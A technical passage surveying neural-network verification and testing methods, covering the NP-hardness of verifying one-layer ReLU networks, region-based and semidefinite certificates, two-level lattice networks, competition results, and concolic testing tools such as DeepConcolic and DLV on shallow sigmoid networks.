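SAT ReLU is hard because it encodes *3-SAT*. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each made of three literals joined by "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. The question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. No known method answers this in polynomial time for all formulas.

For a formula with $c$ clauses and $v$ variables, Manino's networks have one input per variable, $c + 2v$ hidden neurons, and two outputs. One set of weights that fits this design works as follows for the single clause "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$".

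1. True becomes 1 and false becomes 0, so "not $x_2$" becomes $1 - x_2$. The clause is true when $x_1 + (1 - x_2) + x_3 \ge 1$.
2. One hidden neuron measures how far the sum falls short of 1:
$$h = \max(0,\; 1 - x_1 - (1 - x_2) - x_3) = \max(0,\; x_2 - x_1 - x_3).$$
With inputs of 0 and 1, $h$ is 1 only at (0, 1, 0), the one assignment that makes the clause false.
3. The first output is $y_1 = 1 - h$. With several clauses it is 1 minus the sum of their neurons, so $y_1 \ge 1$ means that every clause is true.
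4. The inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, so the network also has to detect fractions. Two more neurons per variable compute
$$\max(0, x_i) - \max(0, 2x_i - 1),$$
which rises from 0 to a peak of ½ at $x_i = ½$ and falls back to 0 at $x_i = 1$. The second output $y_2$ is the sum of these terms, so $y_2 \le 0$ forces every input to be exactly 0 or 1.
5. The query asks for an input with $y_1 \ge 1$ and $y_2 \le 0$. The point (1, 0, 0) is one, so the formula has a solution and the verifier should report a violation.

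This network has seven hidden neurons, one for the clause and six for the variables. A computer can quickly translate any 3-SAT formula this way, so a fast verifier for all ReLU networks with one hidden layer would also solve 3-SAT quickly. Verification is therefore NP-hard even for these networks.

The fourth step is essential. At the midpoint, where every input is ½, each literal equals ½ and each clause adds up to 1.5, so $y_1$ is 1 for every formula, solvable or not. Only $y_2$ excludes that point. A verifier that bounds each neuron with one pair of lines loses this information, because the upper line for $\max(0, 2x_i - 1)$ is $x_i$. The lower bound on each term of $y_2$ is then $x_i - x_i = 0$, so the midpoint looks like a valid solution.

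With these weights, SuperSimple should not have been able to prove any of the 50 unsolvable formulas, yet its reported results include 31 proofs and 14 errors. Rounding may explain both numbers. The query requires $y_1 \ge 1$, and $y_1$ can never exceed 1, so a computed upper bound of 0.9999999 looks like a proof whether or not the formula has a solution. If the benchmark's real weights behave like these, SuperSimple may have got some of the 31 correct verdicts by luck.

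### Why a small number of inputs helps

In *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, Ferlez and Shoukry (2020) prove that the time needed to verify a one-layer ReLU network grows only polynomially with the number of neurons if everything else, including the number of inputs, stays fixed. This seems at first to contradict the hardness result.

Their algorithm divides the input space into regions. Within a region, no hidden neuron switches between inactive and active, so the network is linear there. A neuron switches where its weighted sum is zero, so the boundaries between regions are straight lines when there are two inputs and flat surfaces called *hyperplanes* when there are more. In every region, the algorithm solves one linear program for each inequality in the output condition. If no region contains a violation, the property is proven.

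The number of regions is much smaller than the number of on-off patterns. Three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, so at least one of the eight patterns of three neurons never occurs. In general, $N$ hyperplanes in $n$ dimensions create at most

$$\binom{N}{0} + \binom{N}{1} + \dots + \binom{N}{n}$$

regions. For fixed $n$ this grows roughly like $N^n/n!$, while the number of patterns is $2^N$. For the two-neuron ReLU example the formula gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, which are the four cases found earlier.

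| Inputs | Regions with 128 neurons, at most | Regions with 256 neurons, at most | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8,257 | 32,897 | 4 times |
| 5 | 276 million | 9 billion | 33 times |
| 30 | $2 \times 10^{29}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{39}$ | 6 billion times |

The algorithm also needs a way to find the regions without trying all $2^N$ patterns. It uses a known search method that moves from each region to its neighbours and solves small linear programs to see which neighbours exist. For a network with $m$ outputs, $p$ output inequalities and $q$ input inequalities, the total running time is at most

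$$p \cdot O\!\left(\frac{m\,n^2\,N^{\,n+2}}{n!}\right) \cdot \mathrm{LP}(N + q,\; n),$$

where $\mathrm{LP}(a, b)$ is the time for a linear program with $a$ constraints and $b$ variables. The number of inputs $n$ appears in the exponent.

That exponent reconciles the two results. In the SAT encoding, every variable is an input, so a larger formula gives a network with more inputs as well as more neurons. Each neuron $\max(0, 2x_i - 1)$ switches at the hyperplane $x_i = ½$. With $v$ variables, these hyperplanes alone cut the cube of inputs into $2^v$ boxes, one for each truth assignment, so visiting every region means trying every assignment. Ferlez and Shoukry make the same point about an earlier 3-SAT encoding from the Reluplex paper.

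The theorem is encouraging for small controllers with two or three inputs. It is little help for safeNLP, because no verifier could visit $2 \times 10^{29}$ regions. The leading tools solved those instances anyway, probably because few neurons switch inside such a small box.

The argument depends on the network having only one hidden layer. A neuron in a second hidden layer switches along a surface that bends wherever it crosses a first-layer hyperplane, so one hyperplane per neuron no longer describes the regions. In some deep networks, the number of linear pieces grows exponentially with the number of neurons. A shallow network computing the same function might need far more neurons, so flattening a deep network would not necessarily make it easier to verify. The theorem also covers only ReLU networks, because a sigmoid network is not linear in any region.

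### A certificate for one hidden layer

Some methods are designed specifically for shallow networks. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) presents one for classifiers with a single hidden layer. At the time, exact methods could take hours on a single input to a network with a few hundred hidden neurons. The paper's method computes an upper bound instead, and it works for sigmoids as well as ReLUs.

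Let $f(x) = v^\top \sigma(Wx)$ be the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct one. Here $W$ holds the hidden layer's weights, $\sigma$ is the activation function, and $v$ is the wrong class's output weights minus the correct class's. If $f$ stays below zero for every allowed change to the input, no such change can make the network prefer the wrong class. Computing an upper bound on $f$ takes four steps.

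1. If each input coordinate moves by at most $\epsilon$, then $f$ rises by at most $\epsilon$ times the largest possible sum of the absolute slopes of $f$.
2. With one hidden layer, those slopes are $W^\top \mathrm{diag}(v)\,\sigma'(W\tilde{x})$, where $\tilde{x}$ is the changed input. The input matters only through the slope of each neuron's activation function. The method replaces these slopes by free numbers $s_i$, which range from 0 to 1 for a ReLU and from 0 to ¼ for a sigmoid.
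3. For a ReLU network with $m$ hidden neurons and $d$ inputs, this leaves the problem
$$\max_{s \in [0,1]^m,\; t \in [-1,1]^d} \; t^\top W^\top \mathrm{diag}(v)\, s,$$
where $t$ takes care of the absolute values. It multiplies unknowns together and resembles a well-known NP-hard problem about dividing a graph in two.
4. The last step replaces the products of unknowns by the entries of a matrix that may have no negative eigenvalues and whose diagonal entries are at most 1. The result is a *semidefinite program*, which standard solvers can handle efficiently. Its solution is an upper bound on the value in step 3.

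For the sigmoid example, $y = s(x_1 + x_2) - s(x_1 - x_2)$, the calculation starts from the centre of the input square, where $y = 0$, with $\epsilon = 1$. The absolute slopes add up to twice the larger of the two neurons' slopes, so their sum is at most $2 \times ¼ = 0.5$. An exact solution in step 3 would therefore be just enough to prove $y \le 0.5$. The semidefinite program gives only $y \le 0.604$, so the certificate fails. This bound is tighter than the 0.762 from plain intervals but looser than the 0.463 from slanted lines. The slanted lines do better because they account for where each neuron's input lies, whereas the certificate allows a sigmoid to have its steepest slope anywhere.

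The certificate's semidefinite program depends only on the weights, so a user solves it once for each pair of classes and can then check any image with one evaluation of the network and one addition. Raghunathan and colleagues also trained a network to keep the certificate's bound small. On handwritten digits, the network misclassified 4.2% of unaltered test images. The certificate guaranteed that no attack changing each pixel by up to 0.1 could raise the error above 35%.

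The same team soon removed the restriction to one layer. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) introduces a different semidefinite relaxation for ReLU networks of any depth. It gave useful guarantees for three networks that had not been trained for use with it.

Depth still affects how well the newer method works. In *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, Richard Zhang (2020) proves that, for a restricted form of the attack problem, the semidefinite relaxation is exact for one hidden layer under mild assumptions. He also explains why it is usually too cautious for several layers. Some shallow networks remain hard to verify. Solvers can handle semidefinite programs in polynomial time, so if the relaxation were exact for every one-layer problem, it would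 also solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

### Two-level lattice networks

Other specialised tools accept only one particular architecture. A *two-level lattice* (TLL) network is a ReLU network arranged to compute

$$y = \max_{1 \le j \le M} \; \min_{i \in s_j} \; \ell_i(x),$$

where $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_N$ are linear functions of the input and each *selector set* $s_j$ lists some of them. The two levels are the minimum and the maximum. The network itself usually has more than one hidden layer, because the minimum of two numbers already needs a ReLU, $\min(a, b) = a - \max(0, a - b)$, and larger groups need several rounds. Every function that a ReLU network can compute has a TLL form, though it may be much larger.

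The ReLU version of the running example, $\max(0, x_1 + x_2) - \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$, has this one:

$$y = \max\big(\min(0,\; x_2 - x_1),\;\; \min(x_1 + x_2,\; 2x_2)\big).$$

To check whether $y$ can exceed 0.5, we only need to check each minimum separately. The first cannot exceed 0.5 because one of its members is 0. The second exceeds 0.5 wherever $x_1 + x_2 > 0.5$ and $2x_2 > 0.5$, such as at (1, 1). In general, verifying an upper limit on $y$ requires checking one system of linear inequalities per selector set, regardless of how many on-off patterns the neurons have.

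Lower limits are harder to verify. For $y$ to fall below some value $a$, every selector set must contain at least one function below $a$, and the number of ways to choose one function from each set can grow exponentially. *Fast BATLLNN* (Ferlez, Khedr and Shoukry, 2021) avoids this by using regions again. It divides the input space with the hyperplanes $\ell_i(x) = a$ and checks in each region whether the functions below $a$ include one from every set. This takes $N$ hyperplanes, whereas Ferlez and Shoukry's earlier algorithm needed up to $N(N-1)/2$ because it compared every pair of linear functions. With two inputs and 64 functions, the maximum number of regions falls from about two million to 2,081.

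Fast BATLLNN achieves this speed by being less general. It needs the linear functions and selector sets of a TLL network, and it can check only fixed limits on each output. It cannot directly check that one class scores higher than another, which local robustness requires. According to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), the tool could therefore enter only one benchmark, tllverifybench, which James Ferlez had proposed himself.

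Conversely, most general verifiers in 2021 could not read TLL networks in their natural form, which has many parallel paths, one for each selector set. The most direct implementation creates these paths by reshaping the data, which those verifiers did not support. Ferlez and colleagues therefore stacked the paths into one fully connected network, in which every minimum receives the values for all selector sets and zero weights cancel the irrelevant ones. They call this highly sub-optimal but found no other way. The competition uses networks rewritten in the same way, with only two inputs and one output but between 17,000 and 67 million parameters, many of them zero.

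In the 2021 comparison, each tool had 300 seconds for each of 240 networks. Fast BATLLNN solved all of them in a total of 17 seconds on four processor cores. nnenum solved 193, PeregriNN (by members of the same team as Fast BATLLNN) 186, and α,β-CROWN 153. On average, Fast BATLLNN was 960 to 1,800 times faster than the others. Some of that gap may come from the file conversion, since the general tools had to process the added zeros while Fast BATLLNN worked directly with the linear functions. The experiment didn't measure how much the conversion contributed.

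General tools now do much better on these networks. The 2026 benchmark had 32 instances, with about ten minutes for each.

| Tool | Proven (of 20) | Violated (of 12) | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| vibecheck, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT, NeuralSAT | 20 each | 12 each | 0 |
| SobolBox | 20, by sampling | 12 | 0 |
| CORA, Bright | 19 each | 12 each | 0 |
| ACT | 13 | 7 | 0 |
| NNV | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| nnenum | 3 | 11 | 0 |
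| n2v | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Agate | 6 | 0 | 12 |

A few thousand samples cover a two-dimensional square well, which helps explain SobolBox's perfect score. The results have no entry for SuperSimple. The 2021 and 2026 figures are not directly comparable, because the time limits, computers and selection of networks differ. But four general verifiers solved every instance of a benchmark once used to show the advantage of a specialised tool.

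### What to check when a tool rejects a shallow network

Additional layers can make verification harder because they loosen bounds, increase the number of regions, and rule out an exact method that works only for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer. These difficulties would not stop a general verifier from accepting a shallow network, so a rejection usually has another cause. The same applies to a 2020 report that two tools could not handle a shallow network.

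A user can test whether the activation function is the obstacle by replacing both sigmoids in the two-neuron example with ReLUs and leaving everything else unchanged. For the query $y > 0.5$, a working tool should then return "sat" and a point such as (1, 1). If it does, but gives an error on the original network, it lacks support for the sigmoid.

If the ReLU version fails too, the file is the likely cause. A tool can support every activation in a network and still be unable to read how the layers are connected, as has happened with TLL networks. Re-exporting the network as a plain chain of matrix multiplications, additions and activations may solve this.

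The remaining possibility is that the program was written for particular networks. Fast BATLLNN is deliberately and openly restricted in this way because its algorithm needs the lattice structure. Research code can also be restricted for no mathematical reason, for example if it handles only a fixed number of layers or loads only the models from its own paper. Such a program may reject a shallow network even though the verification method would work on it, and only the source code or documentation will show this.

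The competition provides little direct evidence about shallow sigmoid networks. SAT ReLU and safeNLP use only ReLU activations, and no 2026 benchmark description mentions a sigmoid network with a single hidden layer. The six tools that solved every instance of dist_shift should be able to load a smaller sigmoid network made of the same operators.

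## Concolic testing tools and the comparison that could not be run

In *Incremental Verification of Fixed-Point Implementations of Neural Networks*, Sena, Alves and colleagues (2020) checked a small, shallow sigmoid network with their own method. They wanted to run DeepConcolic, a concolic testing tool, and DLV, an early verifier, on the same network, but reported that they could not because neither tool supports shallow networks or activation functions other than ReLU.

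The claim is partly right about DeepConcolic, whose main coverage criteria accept only ReLU layers. The network has two hidden layers, so shallowness doesn't explain the failure. DLV's published method requires neither ReLU layers nor a deep network, but what the DLV program accepts is unconfirmed.

### How DeepConcolic generates a test

Concolic testing was developed for ordinary software. A concolic testing tool runs a program on one input, records which branches the run took, chooses a branch that no run has taken, and uses a solver to find an input that takes it. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2018) applied this idea to neural networks in a tool called DeepConcolic. The method suits ReLU networks well because $\max(0, z)$ written as code is an "if" statement. Each combination of active and inactive neurons, called an *activation pattern*, therefore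 corresponds to a path through the program.

A network has far too many patterns to try them all, so the user picks a *coverage criterion*, a list of requirements for the finished set of tests. The simplest is *neuron coverage*, which requires at least one test to activate each hidden neuron. The coverage figure is the percentage of requirements that the tests meet. DeepConcolic starts with one or more known inputs and repeats these steps:

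1. **Pick a requirement and a test.** It runs the network on all the tests so far and looks for the inactive neuron whose weighted sum comes closest to turning positive. A scaling factor for each layer makes sums in different layers comparable.
2. **Solve for a new input.** A linear program keeps every neuron in earlier layers on its current side of zero, switches the target neuron on, and makes the largest change to any input coordinate as small as possible.
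3. **Check the result.** The new input must lie within a set distance of some input whose correct class is known. If it does, it joins the tests. If not, DeepConcolic tries again, and gives up on the requirement once it has used its computing budget.

At the end, the tool compares the class of each test with that of the nearest known input. If the classes differ, the test is an *adversarial example*.

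The ReLU version of the running example shows the procedure at work if we add a second hidden layer with one neuron:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2), \quad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \quad g = \max(0,\, h_1 - h_2 - 0.5).$$

The neuron $g$ switches on when the old output $h_1 - h_2$ reaches 0.5. Sun and colleagues count a weighted sum of exactly zero as active. Starting from (−0.6, 0.4), where all three neurons are inactive, and leaving out the scaling factors, the search goes like this:

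| Round | Neuron to activate | Starting test | New test | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $h_1$ | (−0.6, 0.4) | (−0.5, 0.5) | 0.1 |
| 2 | $g$ | (−0.5, 0.5) | (−0.25, 0.75) | 0.25 |
| 3 | $h_2$ | (−0.25, 0.75) | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.5 |

Four tests therefore give full neuron coverage. The choice of starting test matters in round 2, because the linear program would have no solution if it started from (−0.6, 0.4). Both first-layer neurons are off at that point, and as long as they stay off, the weighted sum of $g$ stays at −0.5, even though another input activates $g$.

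The distance check can also prevent a requirement from being met. Suppose (−0.6, 0.4) is the only input with a known class and the distance limit is 0.4. DeepConcolic would reject the test from round 3 because it is 0.85 away. No other test could replace it, since activating $h_2$ requires changing the input by at least 0.5.

### Why sign-sign coverage needs two hidden layers

*Sign-sign coverage* is stricter. *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (Berthier, Sun and colleagues, 2021), a guide by DeepConcolic's developers, explains that sign-sign coverage adapts modified condition/decision coverage, which standards for aircraft and car software require. In ordinary software, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. In a network, each neuron counts as a decision, and the neurons in the layer before it are its conditions.

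Take a neuron $i$ in one hidden layer and a neuron $j$ in the next, and write $a_i(x)$ for whether neuron $i$ is active on input $x$. The pair is covered if the tests include two inputs $x$ and $x'$ with

$$a_i(x) \ne a_i(x'), \qquad a_j(x) \ne a_j(x'), \qquad a_l(x) = a_l(x') \;\text{ for every other } l \text{ in the layer of } i.$$

The example has two such pairs, $(h_1, g)$ and $(h_2, g)$. The tests (−0.6, 0.4) and (−0.25, 0.75) cover the first pair, because $h_1$ and $g$ both switch on while $h_2$ stays off. The tests (−0.5, 0.5) and (0.25, 0.25) cover the second pair, because $h_2$ and $g$ both switch on while $h_1$ stays on. The four tests happen to give full sign-sign coverage as well. Without (−0.5, 0.5), the other three would still activate every neuron but would cover only the first pair. For instance, $h_2$ changes between (−0.25, 0.75) and (0.25, 0.25), but $g$ stays on.

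Without $g$, the network has only one hidden layer. Sun and colleagues take pairs only from hidden layers, so the output neurons cannot serve as decisions and the network has no pairs. The list of requirements is then empty, and coverage would be zero divided by zero. This limit comes from the definition and affects only networks with a single hidden layer, for which neuron coverage still works.

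Sigmoid neurons cause a different problem, because "active" no longer has an obvious meaning. Three definitions agree on a ReLU, apart from a sum of exactly zero, and disagree on a sigmoid:

| A neuron is active if | On a sigmoid |
|---|---|
| the activation function leaves its weighted sum unchanged (Sun and colleagues) | true only at a sum of about 0.659 |
| its output is positive (Berthier and colleagues) | always true, so any single test gives full coverage |
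| its weighted sum is at least zero | true for half of the curve |

Only the third is usable, and it is somewhat arbitrary. A ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so a change of sign means that the network has started to behave differently. A sigmoid's slope is about 0.25 on both sides near zero, so a change of sign there doesn't mark a similar change in behavior.

The linear program also fails with sigmoids, but only from the second hidden layer on. The weighted sum of $g$ becomes $s(x_1 + x_2) - s(x_1 - x_2) - 0.5$, and fixing the signs of the first two sums does not make this expression linear. The weighted sums in the first hidden layer are linear in the inputs whatever the activation function, so with the third definition, a linear program could achieve neuron coverage on a sigmoid network with one hidden layer. This method would therefore be easier to apply to a shallower sigmoid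 network.

The sigmoid version also shows why low coverage is hard to interpret. Its output never exceeds 0.462, so no input can activate $g$. A testing tool would search until its budget ran out, and its result would not show whether the neuron was unreachable or the search had failed to reach it.

### What the 2018 experiments found

Sun and colleagues tested one network for handwritten digits (MNIST) and one for small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), both with ReLU hidden neurons. The paper doesn't give the networks' sizes. It compares DeepConcolic with DeepXplore, a tool that follows gradients to find inputs on which several networks disagree. DeepConcolic can limit either the largest change to any pixel or the number of changed pixels. To limit the number of changed pixels, it replaces the linear program with a different optimisation method.

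| Neuron coverage | DeepConcolic, largest change | DeepConcolic, number of pixels | DeepXplore, three modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 97.60% | 95.91% | 80.77% to 82.68% |
| Photographs | 84.98% | 98.63% | 77.56% to 83.25% |

DeepConcolic reached higher coverage than DeepXplore in every case, but it had a 12-hour limit, whereas DeepXplore finished in seconds. Higher coverage did not reliably lead to more failures being found. The next table gives the percentage of adversarial examples for each criterion. *Neuron boundary coverage* requires tests that push a neuron's weighted sum beyond a chosen upper or lower limit.

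| Criterion | Digits, largest change | Photographs, largest change | Digits, number of pixels | Photographs, number of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 13.93% | 0.79% | 0.53% | 5.59% |
| Sign-sign coverage | 0.02% | 0.36% | not run | not run |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 0.20% | 7.71% | 0.09% | 4.13% |

On the digit network, the two ways of measuring change gave nearly the same neuron coverage, yet one produced 26 times the proportion of adversarial examples. Coverage measures how varied the tests are in one particular sense, and is a poor guide to how many errors they will find. Sign-sign coverage also required a lot of computation. The team tested only a subset of neurons, started from 1,000 images instead of one, and left out the pixel-count version because it took too long.

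The 2021 tutorial gives a better idea of the computing resources DeepConcolic needs. In it, Berthier and colleagues ran the tool on a clothing-image network with three ReLU layers.

| Criterion and search | Rounds | Coverage before | Coverage after | New tests | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, changing few pixels | 100 | 36.49% | 56.94% | 92 | 4 |
| Neuron coverage by linear program, first ReLU layer only | 10 | 37.49% | 37.84% | 10 | 0 |
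| Sign-sign coverage by linear program, second ReLU layer as decisions | 10 | 0% | 0.003% | 3 | 0 |

The pixel search took under a minute. The other two runs each took up to 15 minutes, and the sign-sign run needed CPLEX, a commercial solver, because a typical linear program had more than 100,000 constraints. A network with about a dozen hidden neurons would produce far smaller programs, so computational demands alone are unlikely to rule out DeepConcolic for small networks.

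### The vowel network

Sena and colleagues worked with a network that recognises the five vowels in images of 5 × 5 pixels. They describe it as 25-10-4-5, meaning 25 inputs, hidden layers of ten and four neurons, and five outputs. It uses sigmoid activation functions. Its training set had only 200 images, half of them noisy vowels and half non-vowels.

Their tool was ESBMC, a model checker that searches C programs for errors. They extended it to neural networks written in CUDA, the language for programming Nvidia's graphics processors. Because ESBMC follows the program bit by bit, it accounts for the rounding of *fixed-point arithmetic*, which stores every number with a set number of binary digits before and after the point. The program looks up the sigmoid in a table of 4,000 values. For each vowel image, ESBMC searched for another image within a given distance that the network would classify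 differently.

The team describes the other tools' limits differently in two places. In the results, it writes that neither DeepConcolic nor DLV works with shallow networks or with activation functions other than ReLU. In the discussion of related work, it writes that their implementations lack support for the sigmoid *or* for shallow networks, which would be true even if each tool had only one of the two limits. The team gives no version number or error message in either passage, and doesn't specify which tool failed in which way.

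The vowel network isn't shallow by the usual definition. It has the two adjacent hidden layers that sign-sign coverage requires, with 10 × 4 = 40 pairs to cover under the definition of Sun and colleagues.

The team measured sign-sign coverage on this network, using the sign of each neuron's weighted sum. The paper lists these sums for a clean and a noisy image of the letter U. In the first layer, one neuron's sum changes from −1.89 to 4.62, and the other listed sums keep their signs. In the second layer, only the fourth neuron's sum changes sign, from 0.57 to −2.03. The two images therefore cover that pair of neurons, and the sigmoid does not prevent the measurement.

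Even if both tools had run on the network, their coverage percentages would have measured different things. Sena and colleagues count individual neurons, including those in the output layer, and report that three of 14 are covered, or 21%. DeepConcolic counts pairs of hidden neurons. With the five first-layer neurons listed in the printed table (the description says ten), there are 20 pairs, and the two images cover one of them, or 5%.

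### What they compared instead

The planned comparison was impossible, so the team made two others. One was with the ReLU verifier Neurify, on three handwritten-digit networks that came with it. The smallest has two hidden layers of 24 neurons. For one test image, the paper reports ten properties, each an upper limit on one output.

| Checked by | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Neurify | 10 | 0 |
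| ESBMC, 2 binary digits before and 2 after the point | 6 | 4 |
| ESBMC, 4 and 4 | 5 | 5 |
| ESBMC, 8 and 8 | 6 | 4 |
| ESBMC, 16 and 16 | 6 | 4 |

The two tools can disagree here without either being wrong, because Neurify checks the network as a mathematical function, while ESBMC checks a program that stores the network's numbers with few digits. The coarsest format cannot represent −18.77, one of the limits in the properties, so the verdicts for that format partly reflect overflow. The comparison supports the paper's main point, that a network can satisfy a property as a mathematical function and violate it when a program stores its numbers with fewer digits. It includes no running times and is not evidence that either tool is the better verifier.

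The other comparison was with DLV's published running times. According to Sena and colleagues, DLV had taken from a few seconds to 20 minutes to find adversarial examples for networks with 12 layers. They reported an average of about 47 hours for their own 21 cases on the vowel network. Three of those runs timed out, and the times in the paper's table for the other 18 average about 50 hours, ranging from about four hours to more than five days.

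The gap is very large, and ESBMC is clearly slow. But the times come from different networks, images and computers, and the searches had different goals. DLV stepped through selected parts of an image, while ESBMC let every pixel vary and reproduced the arithmetic exactly. On the vowel network, DLV might be faster by a similar factor, or it might miss violations that ESBMC caught, and the published times are not enough to tell.

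Some of the 21 cases were also easy to violate. The paper gives the distance between the clean letters A and O as 2.449. One case requires every image within 2.5 of the O to be labeled O, but that region includes the clean A, so a network that classifies both letters correctly must violate the property. All 18 finished runs ended in a counterexample, so ESBMC found errors in these experiments but never proved that a vowel image is safe.

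### Checking the claim against DeepConcolic

Berthier and colleagues confirm the ReLU restriction. They write that, "for technical reasons", DeepConcolic's structural criteria, which include neuron coverage and sign-sign coverage, can use only layers that end in a ReLU. The tutorial is dated March 2021, a few months after the claim, but the 2018 paper already assumes ReLU in every hidden neuron, so the 2020 version probably had the same restriction.

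The reason is partly mathematical and partly a matter of programming. The linear program cannot represent a sigmoid beyond the first hidden layer. The pixel search doesn't have to, because it tries inputs and checks the resulting neuron values. The 2018 paper's search for Lipschitz violations also only runs the network. It looks for pairs of nearby inputs whose outputs differ by a large multiple of the difference between the inputs. On one digit image it found multiples up to 10.38, compared with 3.23 from a million random pairs. These searches could be extended to sigmoids by redefining "active", without a new method.

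DeepConcolic also has "high-level" criteria, which don't depend on signs. They summarise a layer's outputs by a few main directions of variation, divide each direction into intervals, and target the intervals that existing tests rarely reach. Berthier and colleagues list dense, convolutional, pooling and several other layer types for these criteria, but ReLU is the only activation they name. If a model file stores the sigmoid as a separate layer, a user might select the dense layer before it, but it is unconfirmed whether the program then runs. A quick way to check is the option `--setup-only`, which stops DeepConcolic just before the search begins.

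By 2021, DeepConcolic users could supply their own networks, provided they were feed-forward classifiers in the Keras H5 format. An ONNX file would need converting first. The tool also needs the data set, and its tutorial demonstrates only two, so anyone with unusual data, such as 5 × 5 vowel images, would need to check how to load it.

### Checking the claim against DLV

DLV comes from Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*. It aims to prove that an image keeps its class under a family of small changes, which the paper calls *manipulations*. The method works through the network layer by layer:

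1. Choose a region around the image's values in the current layer, and a set of small steps within it.
2. Apply the steps again and again until they have covered the region, and check the class after each one.
3. If the class changes in a hidden layer, check that some allowed input actually produces those hidden values. If so, it is an adversarial example.
4. If the class never changes, move to the next layer with a region that covers the previous one and steps that are at least as fine. The solver Z3 checks these two conditions.

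The guarantee holds if the steps are *minimal*, meaning that no change of class can go undetected between the two ends of a step. Huang and colleagues concede that computing minimal steps is impractical, but argue that images have a natural smallest step because each pixel takes one of 256 values. Networks with continuous inputs have no natural smallest step. Suppose someone searched the original sigmoid example for outputs above 0.46, starting at the centre and moving in steps of 0.3. The search would reach $x_2 = 0.9$, where the output is at most 0.422, and then leave the square without finding the violations near (0, 1).

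None of these steps requires a ReLU. The paper's definition of a network allows any activation function in each layer, and Liu and colleagues list DLV among the four early tools that accept smooth functions. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) also describes how DLV works without mentioning a ReLU restriction. Sigmoids would still cause some difficulty in step 4, because DLV gives Z3 formulas in linear arithmetic, which cannot express a sigmoid exactly. Searching only the input layer would avoid this, since in principle DLV would only have to run the network on each changed image.

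The method has no minimum depth either. It can start in any layer and stops at the output, so one hidden layer is enough. If DLV rejected the vowel network, the most likely cause is the program itself. For example, its code may load only the image networks from the paper's experiments, which cover four data sets ranging from handwritten digits to the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

| Possible limit | DeepConcolic | DLV |
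|---|---|---|
| No sigmoid | program, and partly method | not in the published method; program unconfirmed |
| No network with one hidden layer | sign-sign coverage only, by definition | not in the published method; program unconfirmed |
| Only supplied networks | no, by 2021 | unconfirmed |

So the sigmoid is the only documented reason for DeepConcolic to reject the vowel network, and there is no documented reason for DLV to reject it. The 2020 sentence, even if repeated elsewhere, is not evidence that shallow networks are hard to test.

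### Other concolic and symbolic tools

Concolic testing of networks still depends heavily on the ReLU. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes it as the 2018 paper does, with an activation pattern encoded as a linear program. The survey criticises current methods because they optimise coverage of individual neurons, which it describes as a limited picture of what a network does.

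| Tool | How it generates inputs | Layers | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepConcolic | linear programs, pixel search, gradients | dense, convolutional, pooling | ReLU for structural criteria |
| DeepCover | linear programs for sign-sign and related coverage | unconfirmed | ReLU in the published encoding |
| DeepCheck | symbolic execution of the network as a program | unconfirmed | unconfirmed |
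| PyCT-based tools | concolic testing of Python code | unconfirmed | unconfirmed |
| ESBMC with CUDA models | model checking | dense | ReLU, and sigmoid through a table |

DeepCover is an earlier tool by some of DeepConcolic's developers, who reused its linear programs in DeepConcolic. Sena and colleagues describe DeepCheck as translating the network into an ordinary program and then applying symbolic execution, which treats the inputs as unknowns and collects the conditions for each path through the program. Researchers have also adapted PyCT, a concolic tester for Python programs, to neural networks. It is unconfirmed whether any concolic tool released in 2025 or 2026 supports sigmoid layers.

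Sigmoids are difficult for tools that treat a network as a program. Code for a ReLU branches at zero, so the tool can look for a new path at every neuron, but code that computes $1/(1 + e^{-z})$ doesn't branch. One test of a pure sigmoid network therefore runs all the code for every hidden neuron, leaving no new branches to find there. The solver must also handle the exponential whenever a later condition depends on it. The table in the vowel program avoids the exponential and introduces branches, since the code treats inputs below −20, inputs of 20 or more, and inputs in between as separate cases. But these branches mark where the table ends, so a test set that covers all three may still contain only one input from the steep middle of the curve.

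## Changing the network so that a tool accepts it

If no tool accepts a network, the user can change the network. Some changes don't alter the function it computes, so a proof about the new version also applies to the original. Larger changes produce an approximation, a different network or a C program, and the user then has to work out what a proof about the result implies for the original.

### Rewrites that keep the same function

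The smallest change is to the file format. PyTorch can export networks to ONNX, and converters exist for TensorFlow and Keras. Running the old and new versions on the same inputs afterwards helps catch conversion mistakes, which would mean verifying the wrong network.

A sigmoid in the output layer is often unnecessary for verification. Suppose that the output is $s(v)$ and the property is a threshold on it. The sigmoid always increases, so

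$$s(v) \le t \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad v \le \ln\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

A requirement that the sigmoid's output stay at or below 0.9 becomes $v \le 2.197$, where $v$ is the sigmoid's input. The threshold is rounded down to make the new requirement slightly stricter. For tanh, an output threshold $t$ becomes $\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+t}{1-t}$. If all the hidden layers use ReLU, removing the final sigmoid leaves a pure ReLU network, which suits nnenum and Bright.

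This change also preserves local robustness, because applying a sigmoid to every class score, or a softmax to all of them, doesn't change which score is highest. It does not preserve properties about amounts, such as "the two outputs differ by less than 0.1". The example network's sigmoids can't be removed, because they are in the hidden layer.

The equivalence holds in exact arithmetic, but rounding can break it. In 32-bit arithmetic, the sigmoids of 18 and 20 both round to 1, so the original program gives two classes the same score where the rewritten network scores one higher.

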